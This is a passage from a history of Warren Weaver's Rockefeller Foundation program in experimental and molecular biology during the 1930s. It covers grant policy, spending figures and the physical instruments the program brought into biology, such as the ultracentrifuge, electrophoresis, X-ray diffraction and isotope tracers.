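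The small grant-in-aid, of $100 to $1,000, paid for one limited piece of work. Weaver intended it mostly for former fellows in their first jobs. It gave an officer close control over what the money bought, but many small awards took a lot of effort to administer, and the trustees disliked scattering money.

The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced Weaver to suspend the institutional grants and the scattered small ones, which left the project grant. It paid about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, for a total of roughly $20,000. It went to one scientist or a group, often from different departments, and usually funded the use of a physical technique on a biological problem. Weaver had thought of it as a provisional compromise between large institutional grants and small individual ones, but it became his favorite, partly because of its size. Kohler observes that it was large enough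 to avoid the complaint about scattering money and small enough not to look extravagant.

Funding individual projects also gave Weaver more control than the alternatives. He could pick each project for its long-term promise and shape it before the trustees saw it. When the grant ended, he could use the results to decide whether to continue. Because he was paying for work on a problem rather than supporting a department, he could bring together a chemist and a biologist whose departments had no reason to collaborate.

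The Rockefeller Foundation reported in 1934 that it had given Amherst College $21,000 for research on growth and development in animals, with $9,200 for apparatus and $11,800 for technical assistants' wages over five years. None of it went to the professors' own salaries. Universities also paid the overheads on Weaver's projects, so a modest grant could make an existing laboratory much more productive. This also meant that a scientist needed a post and a laboratory before the foundation's money was of much use.

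The division had made only five project grants by the end of 1933. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 6 in genetics, and 7 in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition. Americans got 31 of them. The other eight went to Europe, six of them for biochemistry. At the average rate, all 39 would have cost about $260,000 a year, around an eighth of the $2 million a year that Weaver later recalled having available.

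Some useful grants fitted none of these types. In 1934 the foundation gave Cornell University $5,000 for a clearing house that stored and exchanged seed from different genetic strains of maize. More than fifty maize geneticists shared information through it, which mattered because they could raise only one generation a year and publication could take several more years. Another $9,000 paid for a center at Cold Spring Harbor that kept stocks of fruit flies with more than 500 known genes or combinations of genes. Individual laboratories had been keeping between 50 and 200 stocks alive, many rarely used, because a lost gene might never turn up again. These small grants served a whole field without the officers having to guess whose research would succeed.

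### Renewals and larger grants

The foundation could continue supporting work beyond a three-year limit. It had supported the physicist William Astbury's study of protein structure at the University of Leeds since 1934, and in 1938 it gave $51,000 for another five years. When the chemist Ian Heilbron moved from Manchester to Imperial College in London, the foundation continued to support him, with $61,200 over seven years. At Columbia University, Erwin Brand had found two dogs with cystinuria, a hereditary disorder in which an amino acid forms kidney stones. The foundation gave him $5,000 in 1936 to try breeding them and $12,200 in 1938, by which time the breeding had produced puppies with the disorder.

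These renewals let Weaver start small and commit more once he had seen some results. They also meant that his early choices shaped later spending, since scientists the officers already knew had an advantage over those they had never visited.

As the economy recovered, the trustees began to prefer larger projects again. In November 1936 Weaver told Tisdale that the strict policies of the past two years were ending and urged him to look for bigger institutional grants, like one then being considered for chemistry at Oxford. Tisdale worried that the trustees' dislike of small projects would endanger the grants-in-aid, but they survived, and in 1938 the division made 57 of them, worth between $350 and $7,500 each. By then the typical research grant had also grown, with five years the most common term and several recipients getting more than $10,000 a year.

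### Weaver's tests for a field

Weaver judged fields within biology by much the same tests he had used to choose biology itself. According to Kohler, who draws largely on a progress report Weaver wrote in May 1936, the ideal field had some past success and obvious potential. It was not so poor that it needed a large investment before producing results, or so rich that more money would add little.

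Weaver was content to spend little on experimental embryology, the study of how an egg develops into an animal. He expected chemistry and X-ray analysis to produce important advances there eventually, but not for some time, and he thought the field was small but healthy and didn't need special stimulation. This took some restraint, because biologists were then very excited about the "organizer," a region of the embryo that seemed to direct the development of the rest by chemical means.

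In nutrition research, Weaver funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. The field was growing fast and mattered to the public, but government agencies and drug companies already paid for it, so the foundation's money would have made little difference.

Biochemistry met all of Weaver's criteria. It had well-defined problems, a record of success, good laboratories and a supply of recruits, yet parts of it were undeveloped because few biochemists used the new physical methods. More of his projects were in biochemistry than in any other field. Cell physiology and genetics looked promising for similar reasons, although Weaver thought that mammalian genetics would need heavy spending on institutions and staff before it produced results.

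Most of the people Weaver funded in biochemistry were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists, because he thought outsiders were doing the most promising work. Kohler counts only a few biochemists in the usual sense, including Vincent du Vigneaud, Hans Clarke and Hans Krebs, and finds the older leaders of American biochemistry "conspicuously absent." Weaver favored an established discipline for its problems and facilities, and then tried to change who worked on those problems and how.

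Weaver also looked for shortages that held the whole program back. In 1936 he thought the worst shortage was in the organic chemistry of natural substances, which determines the structure of molecules made by living things. Europe was strong in this field, but he wrote that the American leaders in it "can be counted on less than the fingers of one hand." In December 1937 the trustees authorized up to $300,000 over six years for chemistry related to biology at Caltech, which was building up its organic chemistry.

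The tests conflict, because a field with a good record and obvious potential is likely to attract other funders, and one that other funders ignore may have been ignored for good reason. Weaver got around this by looking for neglected problems inside successful disciplines, where a new technique could make a quick difference. Kohler adds that applying new physical techniques to old biological problems was "almost certain" to yield something new and often striking. The approach pleased trustees who wanted visible results, but it also biased the program toward research that could produce them soon.

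### The field the foundation declined to build

Biophysics was the hardest case for a program that applied physics to life. In 1936 Weaver thought the field lacked a core of shared problems and methods. It also had little academic standing and few departments or outstanding investigators, and many biologists disliked the word itself. In October 1938 he called it "an orphan subject" while writing about opportunities for a new foundation that was considering experimental biology. He recommended the field to donors with faith and patience.

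Kohler explains that building the field would have meant endowing professorships, constructing laboratories, and systematically recruiting and training people, which the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. Project grants were not enough, because they paid for assistants and apparatus for scientists who already had university jobs. Young physicists were looking for permanent jobs, which three years of research money would not supply.

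The foundation refused even though it had the money for chairs in biophysics. In the same year it promised the University of Chicago $1.5 million toward a permanent endowment for biological research if the university raised another $500,000 by June 1941. It added $180,000 to support the work in the meantime. The money was for established departments, including zoology, botany, biochemistry, physiology and anatomy.

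The foundation paid for a good deal of biophysical research. It supported three fellows in the subject in 1938, and in his retrospective Weaver put total spending on biology and physics together at $3.3 million between 1932 and 1958. But it spent this money on people and projects, and left universities to decide whether biophysics should have its own departments and careers. The program's reputation for creating a field out of nothing therefore needs an important qualification. Biophysics had interested people but no posts, and Weaver judged that the foundation would do better to change disciplines that already had posts.

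### The division of work with Gregg in 1937

Weaver had begun under the protection of Alan Gregg's psychiatry program, and for several years the two men divided borderline projects case by case. They decided, for example, who would fund Einar Lundsgaard's work on the chemistry of muscle contraction and Henry Dale's on acetylcholine, a chemical that transmits signals between nerves. At first the trustees liked this cooperation because it reassured them that the divisions were not becoming separate territories.

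The overlap between the two divisions later became a problem. Before 1928 the trustees had mostly made decisions about institutions and public health, which they felt able to judge. Now they were approving large sums for research they could not evaluate, and they could not tell whether the officers had brought them the best proposals. Inefficiency and duplication were easier to criticize, and two divisions working in the same fields were open to that criticism. Fosdick succeeded Mason as president in 1936 and tried to improve relations between trustees and officers. In 1937 he separated the divisions by subject and gave Gregg endocrinology, nutrition and sex biology.

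Weaver was glad to be rid of subjects that had gone out of fashion, but he did not want a smaller program. An unofficial rule kept the divisions roughly equal in size, and he argued that a program "narrowed on the one flank" should widen elsewhere. A week after the trustees approved the separation, he pressed Fosdick to accept organic and physical chemistry, which the foundation had considered too distant from experimental biology. He also asked for a biochemist on his staff.

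In October 1938 Weaver proposed that outside experts survey the program's main fields, and his order of preference shows the program's direction. He put biochemistry first, with overlapping surveys by a biochemist and an organic chemist, followed by genetics and then general and cellular physiology. Embryology would need only a shorter study, and biophysics might "eventually" get one.

The new boundary was looser in practice than on paper. The division's grants for 1938 still included $75,000 for work on nutrition at the University of Illinois, where William Rose was identifying the amino acids an animal must get from its food. Another $120,000 went to laboratories in London and Zurich for research on vitamins, sex hormones and related substances, work the annual report classed as organic chemistry. Weaver had given up the parts of these subjects closest to the clinic but kept much of the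 chemistry.

### A new name for part of the program

The program still lacked a good name. Weaver later wrote that "vital processes" had been confusing and that "experimental biology" was misleading unless readers took it very broadly. A committee of experts reviewed the program in 1938 and approved of it enthusiastically, but it was also uneasy about the name "experimental biology."

In his section of the foundation's annual report for 1938, Weaver announced "a new branch of science—molecular biology—which is beginning to uncover many secrets" about the smallest units of the living cell. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a historical survey from CSPO, a science-policy center at Arizona State University, treats this as the first use of the term. Kohler credits Weaver with coining it but notes that Weaver and Fosdick both used it in 1938. Fosdick's review at the front of the same report had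 a section headed "Molecular Biology."

Fosdick defined the subject by the size of what it studied. Nineteenth-century biologists had taken the cell as their basic unit, while physicists and chemists had already moved on to molecules and atoms. Now biologists were beginning to explain life in terms of genes and other parts of cells, and recently even "molecular structure and forces." Instruments developed by physicists and chemists had made this possible, and Fosdick used this to answer people who wanted a moratorium on physical research. He called the work so far "a small but significant salient" in biology and warned that an organism might be more than the sum of its parts.

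The label covered rather different work from what people later called molecular biology. The eight grants under that heading in Weaver's section were mostly for research on muscles, nerves, proteins, hormones and how the body uses food. Genetics had a separate heading, though a few of the eight projects touched on heredity. At the University of Rochester, for example, Curt Stern was raising fruit flies on food containing radioactive phosphorus to see whether it caused mutations. Phosphorus is part of nucleic acid, and according to the report, nobody clearly understood how nucleic acid was related to genes.

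Weaver and Fosdick disagreed slightly about which grants counted as molecular biology. Fosdick counted four as molecular biology proper, said that three more included important elements of it, and put du Vigneaud's work on proteins and hormones at Cornell under organic chemistry. Weaver's section of the report listed all eight under the heading of molecular biology. None of the 81 fellows that year had molecular biology as a field of study.

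### How much of the money went to the field

In 1933, "vital processes" received 26 percent of new grants, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's table. By 1938 practically all the division's money went to biology of some kind, but only 11 percent of it was for projects under the new name, "molecular biology." Accounts of the program sometimes say that about 80 percent of the division's money went to molecular biology, but the annual reports do not support that figure for either year.

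| Heading in the 1938 report | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General research in experimental biology | $1,728,620 | 61.1% |
| Molecular biology | $310,900 | 11.0% |
| Organic chemistry | $190,000 | 6.7% |
| Small grants-in-aid for 1939 | $160,000 | 5.7% |
| Physical chemistry | $147,500 | 5.2% |
| Fellowships | $140,000 | 4.9% |
| Genetics | $77,850 | 2.8% |
| Nutrition | $75,000 | 2.7% |
| Total | $2,829,870 | |

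The 11 percent figure is too strict a measure, because much of the chemistry and genetics served the same purpose. Adding organic chemistry, physical chemistry and genetics brings the share to 26 percent. The year was also unusual, since the Chicago grants made up 59 percent of the total. Without them, the four headings make up 63 percent of the rest, and counting some of the fellowships and small grants would raise that slightly.

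A figure of 80 percent is plausible only for experimental biology as a whole. Weaver's retrospective covers $88.3 million of spending from 1932 through 1958, of which $48.9 million went to experimental biology. About a third of the total went to agriculture, which the division began supporting in the early 1940s. Without agriculture and a late virus research program, experimental biology's share was well over four-fifths.

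Nearly half of that $48.9 million, however, was basic support for biology in general. Another $11.1 million went to the ordinary branches of biology. The chart lists eight of these, including molecular biology, ecology and embryology. About $14.4 million, or 29 percent, went to work that joined biology with chemistry, physics or mathematics, the program's original idea. Weaver warned that someone else sorting the same grants might have put many of them in different categories.

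The foundation shifted its money from capital investment to research grants. Capital investment had taken two-thirds of the division's spending in the years just before Weaver arrived. From 1932 through 1958, endowment and buildings took less than 8 percent, even with the Chicago endowment included, while research grants took more than 60 percent.

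## The physical instruments the program brought into biology

Many of Weaver's project grants paid for biologists and chemists to use instruments from physics. They needed them because the molecules they wanted to study were too small to see. A light microscope cannot show detail much finer than half the wavelength of light, or about 2,000 angstroms (an angstrom is a hundred-millionth of a centimeter). A molecule of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is about 55 angstroms across. Researchers had to work out its weight, charge and structure from how it moved through a liquid, scattered X-rays or absorbed light.

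The foundation paid for very little of the original invention. Physicists and chemists had usually worked out the principle of a technique before 1932, and the foundation then paid to adapt it to biological material or to put the apparatus in more laboratories. Adapting a technique can let researchers study a question that nobody could study before, while buying another copy of a working machine mostly lets a laboratory start sooner.

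### Weighing molecules in the ultracentrifuge

Theodor Svedberg, a chemist at Uppsala in Sweden, developed the ultracentrifuge in the 1920s. Proteins in a standing solution do not settle under gravity, because they are so small that the jostling of water molecules keeps them mixed. An ultracentrifuge spins the solution to produce a much larger force, which *Fosdick's First*, a Time article on the foundation's spending, put at 350,000 times gravity. The protein then settles toward the outer end of the spinning chamber and leaves clear liquid behind, while a camera records how fast the boundary between them moves.

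Settling speed alone does not give a molecule's weight, because a compact molecule settles faster than a stringy one of the same weight. Svedberg got around this by measuring diffusion as well. In the spinning chamber, each molecule soon reaches a steady speed u at which the outward force, less the buoyancy of the liquid, equals the friction:

m(1 − v̄ρ)ω²r = fu

Here m is the molecule's mass, v̄ is the volume that a gram of the protein takes up in solution, and ρ is the liquid's density. The rotation rate is ω, the distance from the axis is r, and f measures the friction, which depends on the molecule's size and shape. Dividing the speed by the centrifugal acceleration ω²r gives the sedimentation coefficient, s = m(1 − v̄ρ)/f.

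Nobody could measure f directly. But the same friction slows a molecule's random drift through still liquid, and the diffusion coefficient D, which measures that drift, equals RT/(Nf). R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and N is the number of molecules in a mole. Dividing s by D removes the friction, and with it the problem of shape. Since the molar mass M is N times m, the result is the Svedberg equation:

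M = sRT / [D(1 − v̄ρ)]

Typical published values for hemoglobin in water at 20 °C are s = 4.6 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, D = 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹ square meters per second and v̄ = 0.749 cubic centimeters per gram. The density of water is 0.998 grams per cubic centimeter, so 1 − v̄ρ is 0.2525. With R = 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin and T = 293 kelvin:

M = (4.6 × 10⁻¹³ × 8.314 × 293) / (6.9 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.2525) ≈ 64.3 kilograms per mole

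A hemoglobin molecule therefore weighs about 64,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom. Adding up its atoms gives about 64,500, and Weaver's 1958 retrospective for the Rockefeller Foundation gave about 68,000. Estimates varied partly because protein is only about a third denser than water, so an error of 1 percent in v̄, the volume each gram of protein takes up in solution, changes the calculated weight by about 3 percent.

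The exact molecular weight of a protein mattered less to biologists than the evidence that it had one. By the later 1920s, Svedberg had found that hemoglobin settled as a substance with a single molecular weight would. If a protein were a loose clump of small molecules, as his fellow colloid chemists held, a solution would contain clumps of many sizes, and the heavier ones would settle faster and blur the boundary. Svedberg's result was strong evidence that proteins are definite molecules, and it made determining their structure a sensible goal.

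The ultracentrifuge weighs whatever holds together in the solution, though, which is not always a single molecule. Early measurements put the weight of insulin at about 36,000. Weaver explained in the retrospective that this was the weight of a cluster of twelve chains, and that insulin could weigh 6,000, 12,000 or 36,000 depending on the conditions. Svedberg proposed from his results that the weights of proteins were simple multiples of a common unit, but later measurements did not support this.

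Svedberg had built his reputation before the program began. According to the encyclopedia biography *Svedberg, The (Theodor)*, he won the 1926 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on disperse systems, in which fine particles are spread through another substance. The foundation later provided a project grant, which Kohler says was for developing the ultracentrifuge for biochemical work.

By Weaver's count, the world had only two high-speed analytical ultracentrifuges in 1936, Svedberg's own and a copy at the Lister Institute in London. The foundation paid for a third at the University of Wisconsin. It cost $27,500 according to Time, more than a typical three-year project grant. Svedberg had worked at Wisconsin in 1923, when Weaver and Mason were on its faculty, so all three men already knew one another's work. A year later the foundation gave what Weaver called "modest aid" to Jesse Beams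 at the University of Virginia, who was developing an electrical drive to replace the turbine in Svedberg's design. According to Kohler, the foundation also paid to build several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States.

The Rockefeller Institute, which was separate from the foundation, also built ultracentrifuges in America, as Kay describes, and Ralph Wyckoff, who ran its biophysics division, worked on their design. Without the Wisconsin grant, fewer American biochemists would have had access to an ultracentrifuge, but some probably still would have within a few years.

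### Sorting proteins by charge

At Uppsala, Arne Tiselius, who had trained under Svedberg, developed a second way to separate proteins. Proteins in water usually carry an electric charge, so they drift when a voltage is applied across the solution. The Russian physicist F. F. Reuss had observed this effect, electrophoresis, in 1809. But the current also heated the liquid, creating swirls that remixed the separated proteins. In the mid-1930s Tiselius reduced the problem by cooling the apparatus to near 4 °C, where the density of water hardly changes with temperature. He used a narrow U-shaped tube and an optical system that showed the boundaries between proteins as peaks on a photograph.

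A molecule's speed in the electric field is roughly its charge times the field strength, divided by the same friction f that slows it in the ultracentrifuge. The two instruments therefore complement each other. Hemoglobin weighs nearly the same as albumin, the most abundant protein in blood serum, and the two settle at similar speeds. But in a neutral solution albumin carries a large negative charge and hemoglobin almost none, so a voltage separates them easily.

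In 1937 Tiselius reported that blood serum contains albumin and at least three groups of other proteins, which he named alpha, beta and gamma globulins. Biologists could now investigate which group did a particular job. Elvin Kabat, an American immunologist, went to Uppsala on a foundation fellowship and worked with Tiselius on antibodies, proteins that help the body resist infection. They immunized rabbits with egg albumin, then added egg albumin to the rabbits' serum, which made the antibodies clump and fall out of solution. The gamma peak shrank, which meant most of these antibodies were gamma globulins.

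A fellowship from the foundation helped revive the work that led to Tiselius's new electrophoresis apparatus. He had already worked on electrophoresis for years in Svedberg's laboratory. The fellowship took him to Princeton in 1934 and 1935, where American biochemists encouraged him to return to the separation of proteins. He completed the apparatus afterward, and the Rockefeller Institute's workshops soon built electrophoresis apparatus of their own.

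### What X-rays showed about proteins

Max von Laue, William Bragg and his son Lawrence had established X-ray diffraction before the First World War. A crystal contains the same arrangement of atoms repeated many times in parallel layers. When X-rays strike it, each layer reflects a small part of the beam, and a ray reflected from the second layer travels slightly farther than one from the first. The reflected waves reinforce one another only when the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, a condition known as Bragg's law:

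nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. At most other angles the waves cancel. The film therefore shows a pattern of spots, and the angle of each spot gives a distance that repeats inside the crystal.

William Astbury used this method at the University of Leeds to study wool, which is mostly a protein called keratin. Wool's long molecules line up along the fiber well enough to produce a rough pattern, even though wool is not a crystal. The structure repeated about every 5.1 angstroms along the fiber in unstretched wool and about every 3.3 angstroms in stretched wool. For X-rays of 1.54 angstroms, a common wavelength, Bragg's law gives an angle of 8.7 degrees for the first spacing and 13.5 degrees for the second.

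In Astbury's explanation, stretching gave the smaller distance because 3.3 angstroms is the length of one amino acid in a straight chain, while 5.1 is the length of a fold that holds three. Three amino acids take up about 10 angstroms when pulled straight, so unfolding would roughly double the length of the fiber, which is about as far as wool can stretch under the right conditions. The Rockefeller Foundation compared the molecule to an accordion in its report for 1938, and said that Astbury had extended many of the results to myosin, a muscle protein. He had also begun to study nerve fibers and chromosomes.

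Astbury was right that the chains were folded in one state and extended in the other, but wrong about the shape of the fold. Linus Pauling and Robert Corey later replaced his fold with a helix. A blurred pattern from a fiber could show that the structure was regular and how often it repeated, but several different folds could fit the same few spots.

Crystals of pure protein gave much sharper patterns. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot in Cambridge photographed crystals of pepsin, a digestive enzyme, kept wet in the liquid they had grown in. The many sharp spots showed that the molecules were alike and regularly arranged, which supported Svedberg's evidence. Bernal and Crowfoot could also measure the size of the repeating unit, but they could not locate the atoms.

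Part of the obstacle was that film records how strong each reflected ray is, but not how its waves line up with those of the other rays. Calculating a structure directly requires both, so crystallographers had to guess a structure, compute the pattern it would produce, compare that with the film and try again. Weaver wrote in the retrospective that this could take "months or even years of trial and error," with chemists ruling out unlikely guesses. The method was practical for small molecules, but a protein has thousands of atoms and far too many possible arrangements. Max Perutz found a way around the problem for proteins only in 1953, by attaching heavy atoms to them and comparing the patterns with and without those atoms. As late as 1957, the most complex biological molecule that crystallographers had essentially solved with X-rays was vitamin B12, with 181 atoms.

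X-rays gave quicker results on larger structures. At Washington University in St. Louis, Francis Schmitt used them to study the myelin sheath, the soft white covering around many nerve fibers. According to the foundation's 1938 report, he and his colleagues found alternating layers of protein and fatty material. To check the layers' thickness, they planned to build artificial films from the same substances, with a known number of layers, and measure them with light. They had also found a way to X-ray a nerve while stimulating it, to see whether its molecules moved as a signal passed.

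Mason had funded X-ray work before Weaver arrived. In 1930 the division made grants to Laue, William Bragg and Pauling, mostly for chemistry. Weaver extended the support to biological material. Astbury's grants began in 1934, after his first studies of wool. In 1935 Schmitt received $16,500 over three years, and in 1938 he and the embryologist Viktor Hamburger shared $50,000 over five years. In these cases the foundation paid to adapt a mature technique. Astbury built his own X-ray tube to suit biological fibers.

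### Following labeled atoms through the body

Biochemists in 1930 could measure what an animal ate and excreted, but they could not easily follow food through the body. Once an amino acid from a meal passed through the wall of the intestine, it mixed with identical amino acids already in the body. Isotopes solved this problem. They are atoms of the same element with different weights, and living things treat them almost identically. A chemist can build a rare isotope into a food, feed it to an animal and later look for the isotope in the animal's tissues.

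In 1923 the Hungarian chemist George de Hevesy used radioactive lead to study how plants take up minerals, but animals do not need lead. The method became much more useful in 1934, when Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie showed how to make ordinary elements radioactive. Hevesy was then at the physicist Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen and worked with the physiologist August Krogh. In 1935 he and Ole Chiewitz gave rats radioactive phosphorus and found that much of it entered their bones, and that even in adult animals the skeleton kept exchanging phosphorus with the blood.

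Radioactivity was little help for some of the most important elements. Nitrogen's longest-lived radioactive isotope has a half-life of ten minutes, and researchers had no long-lived radioactive carbon until 1940. But these elements also have stable heavy isotopes, which researchers can detect by weight. Harold Urey of Columbia University discovered heavy hydrogen, or deuterium, in 1931, and later found ways to concentrate heavy nitrogen. In 1934 the foundation gave a project grant to Urey and a group of Columbia biologists and biochemists for biological research with heavy water, which contains deuterium.

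The best-known results came from Rudolf Schoenheimer, a German refugee in Columbia's biochemistry department. He worked with David Rittenberg, a chemist trained under Urey. Most biochemists then thought of the adult body as something like an engine, with food as the fuel and the tissues as machinery that wore out slowly. On this view, an animal that was not gaining weight would burn the fat in its food rather than its stored fat.

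Schoenheimer and Rittenberg tested this in 1935 by feeding mice a fat that contained deuterium. The diet was low in fat and the mice did not get fatter, so they should have burned nearly all of it. After a few days, much of the labeled fat was in their fat tissue. Since their total fat had not risen, a similar amount of old fat must have left. The mice were continually storing new fat and burning old fat, even while their weight stayed the same.

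The group used heavy nitrogen to study the same question in protein. In 1939 they fed adult rats leucine, an amino acid, with heavy nitrogen in one part of the molecule and deuterium in another. After three days more than half of the heavy nitrogen was in the rats' body proteins, although the rats were not growing. The group also found deuterium in leucine from the proteins, which meant that whole amino acids had gone in and ruled out the explanation that nitrogen atoms had simply swapped places without any protein breaking down. Some of the heavy nitrogen had moved to other amino acids, so the body was rebuilding the amino acids as well as the proteins. In its report for 1938, the Rockefeller Foundation already described the body's proteins as "constantly being broken up and reassembled."

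Tracer experiments could also mislead, because they show where the labeled atoms go, and the rest of the molecule may go elsewhere. The same report describes how Vincent du Vigneaud fed animals methionine, an amino acid containing sulfur, with deuterium in chosen positions. He found the deuterium in the same relative positions in another amino acid, cystine, and the report concluded that the body converts methionine to cystine in a single reaction. In 1944 du Vigneaud's group repeated the test with labels on the carbon and sulfur, and only the sulfur turned up in the cystine, because cystine's carbon chain comes from a different amino acid.

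The foundation gave Columbia $71,500 in 1938 to continue the tracer work for five years. This was one of its larger research grants that year, and perhaps the instrument grant with the best claim to have opened a new subject. Urey, a physical chemist, had discovered deuterium without the program, but the foundation paid to bring his isotopes to people who studied metabolism.

The foundation also helped supply radioactive atoms. The best source was the cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence had developed at the University of California. It uses a magnet and a rapidly alternating voltage to accelerate charged particles as they circle, then fires them at a target. The collisions can make atoms radioactive directly or release neutrons that do so. Between 1937 and 1939 the foundation made grants for cyclotrons or other isotope equipment in Copenhagen, Paris, Minnesota, Berkeley, Rochester, New York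 and St. Louis.

These grants often supplemented other funders' investments. Lawrence received $30,000 in 1938 toward completing a new cyclotron for biology and medicine. The University of Rochester already had a cyclotron for nuclear physics, and the foundation gave it $35,000 over three years so that assistants could run the machine at night for the biologists. Seven other departments used the radioactive atoms it produced. George Whipple, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on anemia, followed radioactive iron from the intestine to the liver, bone marrow and red blood cells, while Wallace Fenn tested how easily potassium moved in and out of muscle and nerve cells. At about $11,700 a year for seven departments, the Rochester grant was probably one of the program's better bargains.

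### Measuring substances by their light

Every substance absorbs some wavelengths of light more strongly than others, so a chemist can identify it by passing light through a solution and seeing which wavelengths are missing. The amount of absorption gives the concentration. If I₀ is the brightness of the light going in and I is the brightness coming out, then:

log₁₀(I₀/I) = εcl

Here c is the concentration, l is the distance the light travels through the solution, and ε is a constant that depends on the substance and the wavelength. The equation also works for mixtures. Leaves contain two forms of chlorophyll, a and b, which absorb light differently. Measuring the absorption at two wavelengths gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives the amount of each form without separating them. Researchers at the University of Chicago did this kind of analysis in the early 1930s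 and then, with foundation money, applied similar methods to sex hormones and body fluids.

Spectroscopy can also detect metals. Heated atoms give off light at wavelengths characteristic of their element, so a trace of metal in a sample produces recognizable lines in the spectrum. At McGill University in Montreal, the physicist John Foster used an improved instrument to measure one hundred-millionth of a gram of lead in a fifth of a cubic centimeter of spinal fluid, or about 50 parts per billion. Doctors at a neurological institute wanted to know how lead moved through the bodies of patients with nervous disorders, and ordinary chemical tests were not sensitive enough.

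The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1935* (1935) lists five grants that relied on these methods, worth $78,650 in total:

| University | Grant in 1935 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| McGill | $24,000 | Lead and other elements in spinal and body fluids |
| Utrecht | $16,800 | Energy exchanges in bacteria and plants |
| Michigan | $14,000 | Measuring the amino acids in proteins |
| Chicago | $14,000 | Hormones, vitamins and enzymes in body fluids |
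| Stockholm | $9,850 | Oxidation in cells, and the effects of ultraviolet light |

Chicago's one-year grant followed a grant of $11,750 in 1934. Some of the money bought a generator with an unusually steady voltage, because a flickering lamp would spoil measurements of brightness. In the Utrecht project, the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver studied bacteria that glow as they use oxygen, and tried to measure the energy the bacteria gave off. The foundation also supported K. W. F. Kohlrausch's work at Graz in Austria, where he studied amino acids with the Raman effect, a small change in the wavelength of light when molecules scatter it.

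Biologists had been using spectroscopes for decades, so the foundation was mostly paying for greater precision. In 1925, David Keilin at Cambridge used a simple spectroscope to observe dark bands in the spectrum of insect muscle that faded when the tissue had oxygen and returned when it did not. The bands came from cytochromes, proteins that pass electrons along as cells use oxygen. In 1935, the foundation gave Cambridge $30,600 for five years of Keilin's research on cells and their enzymes.

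Spectroscopy's most direct contribution to the study of heredity came from Stockholm, where Torbjörn Caspersson combined a microscope with ultraviolet light. Nucleic acids strongly absorb ultraviolet wavelengths that proteins absorb much less, so he could estimate how much nucleic acid was in one small part of a single cell. In the late 1930s he and the geneticist Jack Schultz used the method to study chromosomes and found that the amount of nucleic acid changed with the cell's activity. The method showed that nucleic acids were located where they could be involved with genes, but it did not show their function. DNA and RNA also absorb ultraviolet light in nearly the same way, and the method gave no information about the order of the bases.

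In 1936 Weaver listed the best evidence of the program's deeper influence, and several people on the list used these techniques. Kohler reports that it included Astbury, Thorfin Hogness of the Chicago spectroscopy group, John Runnström of the Stockholm spectroscopy group, and Bohr, Krogh and Hevesy. That so many of them had brought a physical method to a biological problem suggests that Weaver valued this kind of work. Critics have since questioned whether such methods could remake biology without new ideas about what to study.

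### Rare machines and traveling scientists

In the 1930s, a biologist who wanted to use one of these machines usually had to travel to a laboratory that had one. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) describes how a few laboratories built the instruments and held most of the knowledge needed to run them. The main centers were Uppsala for ultracentrifuges, Stockholm and New York for ultraviolet spectroscopy, and Cambridge and Caltech for protein crystallography. People crossed national borders to learn a technique, and usually crossed disciplines too, because running the machines required physicists, chemists and biologists to work together.

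A copy of the ultracentrifuge cost $27,500 and was of little use without someone who could operate it and interpret the photographs. Fellowships therefore helped spread instruments, because a fellow like Kabat could learn the technique in Uppsala and take it home. Rheinberger points out that most of the projects were local collaborations, and that the foundation made up for this by funding fellowships and international meetings.

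In 1941 the foundation began paying to improve the electron microscope, which uses electrons in place of light and can show much finer detail. It then funded electron microscope laboratories that would each serve a whole university. Weaver later found these grants "curious, in retrospect," because the foundation had assumed that a university would need only one such instrument, much as it needed one copy of an expensive reference book. By 1958 a single department often had two or more. He also regarded the cyclotron grants as a temporary phase, because the government's Atomic Energy Commission had become the main supplier of isotopes.

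Some useful methods needed only simple equipment. Around 1905 the Russian botanist Mikhail Tsvet separated the pigments of a leaf by letting an extract seep through a tube of white powder, which held back some pigments more than others. Other scientists made little use of this technique, called chromatography, for decades. In 1944 British chemists showed that a sheet of filter paper could separate amino acids similarly. They put a drop of the mixture near one corner and let a solvent carry its components different distances along the paper. Then they turned the sheet and used a second solvent, which spread the components into a pattern of spots. Frederick Sanger used paper chromatography to help work out the order of the amino acids in insulin, a problem that neither the ultracentrifuge nor X-rays had solved. A program that looked mainly for physicists with powerful instruments could easily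 have overlooked this method.

Companies eventually did more than the foundation to make the large instruments common. Edward Pickels, who had trained with Beams in Virginia, helped found Spinco, which began selling an electrically driven ultracentrifuge in 1947. Rheinberger dates the wide spread of the new technologies to the late 1950s, when researchers could use them without knowing how to build them. Weaver's figures fit that date. The physicist Alfred Nier estimated that in 1940 the world had fewer than a dozen mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight. By 1958 there were many hundreds. The most advanced American ultracentrifuge was then not much larger than an upright piano, and people without special training could run it. While Weaver was writing, he heard that Wisconsin had stopped using the Svedberg machine the foundation had bought for it in 1936.

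## Physicists and chemists who took up biological problems

Weaver wanted physicists and chemists to work on biological problems themselves, as well as lend biologists their machines. But several of his best-known grantees had started turning to biology before he funded them, so they would have looked like successes whether or not the grants made any difference.

### Linus Pauling and hemoglobin

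In the early 1930s Pauling was a chemist at Caltech who used X-rays to determine the structures of minerals and quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. The foundation had supported him since 1930, but during the Depression he had trouble finding money for his older research.

In late November 1934, Weaver told Linus Pauling to expect about $10,000, probably for one year, for work on problems of biological significance (Weaver, 1934, *Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling*). Three days later, Pauling (1934) applied for the same amount each year for three years. He wanted to study hemoglobin, and thought one year was too short for a real test of his methods on such a difficult problem. In three years he expected to learn a good deal about its structure and how it takes up oxygen. Caltech's trustees had pledged another $5,000 a year, and Pauling wrote that he was "anxious to begin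 applying our structural ideas" to biology.

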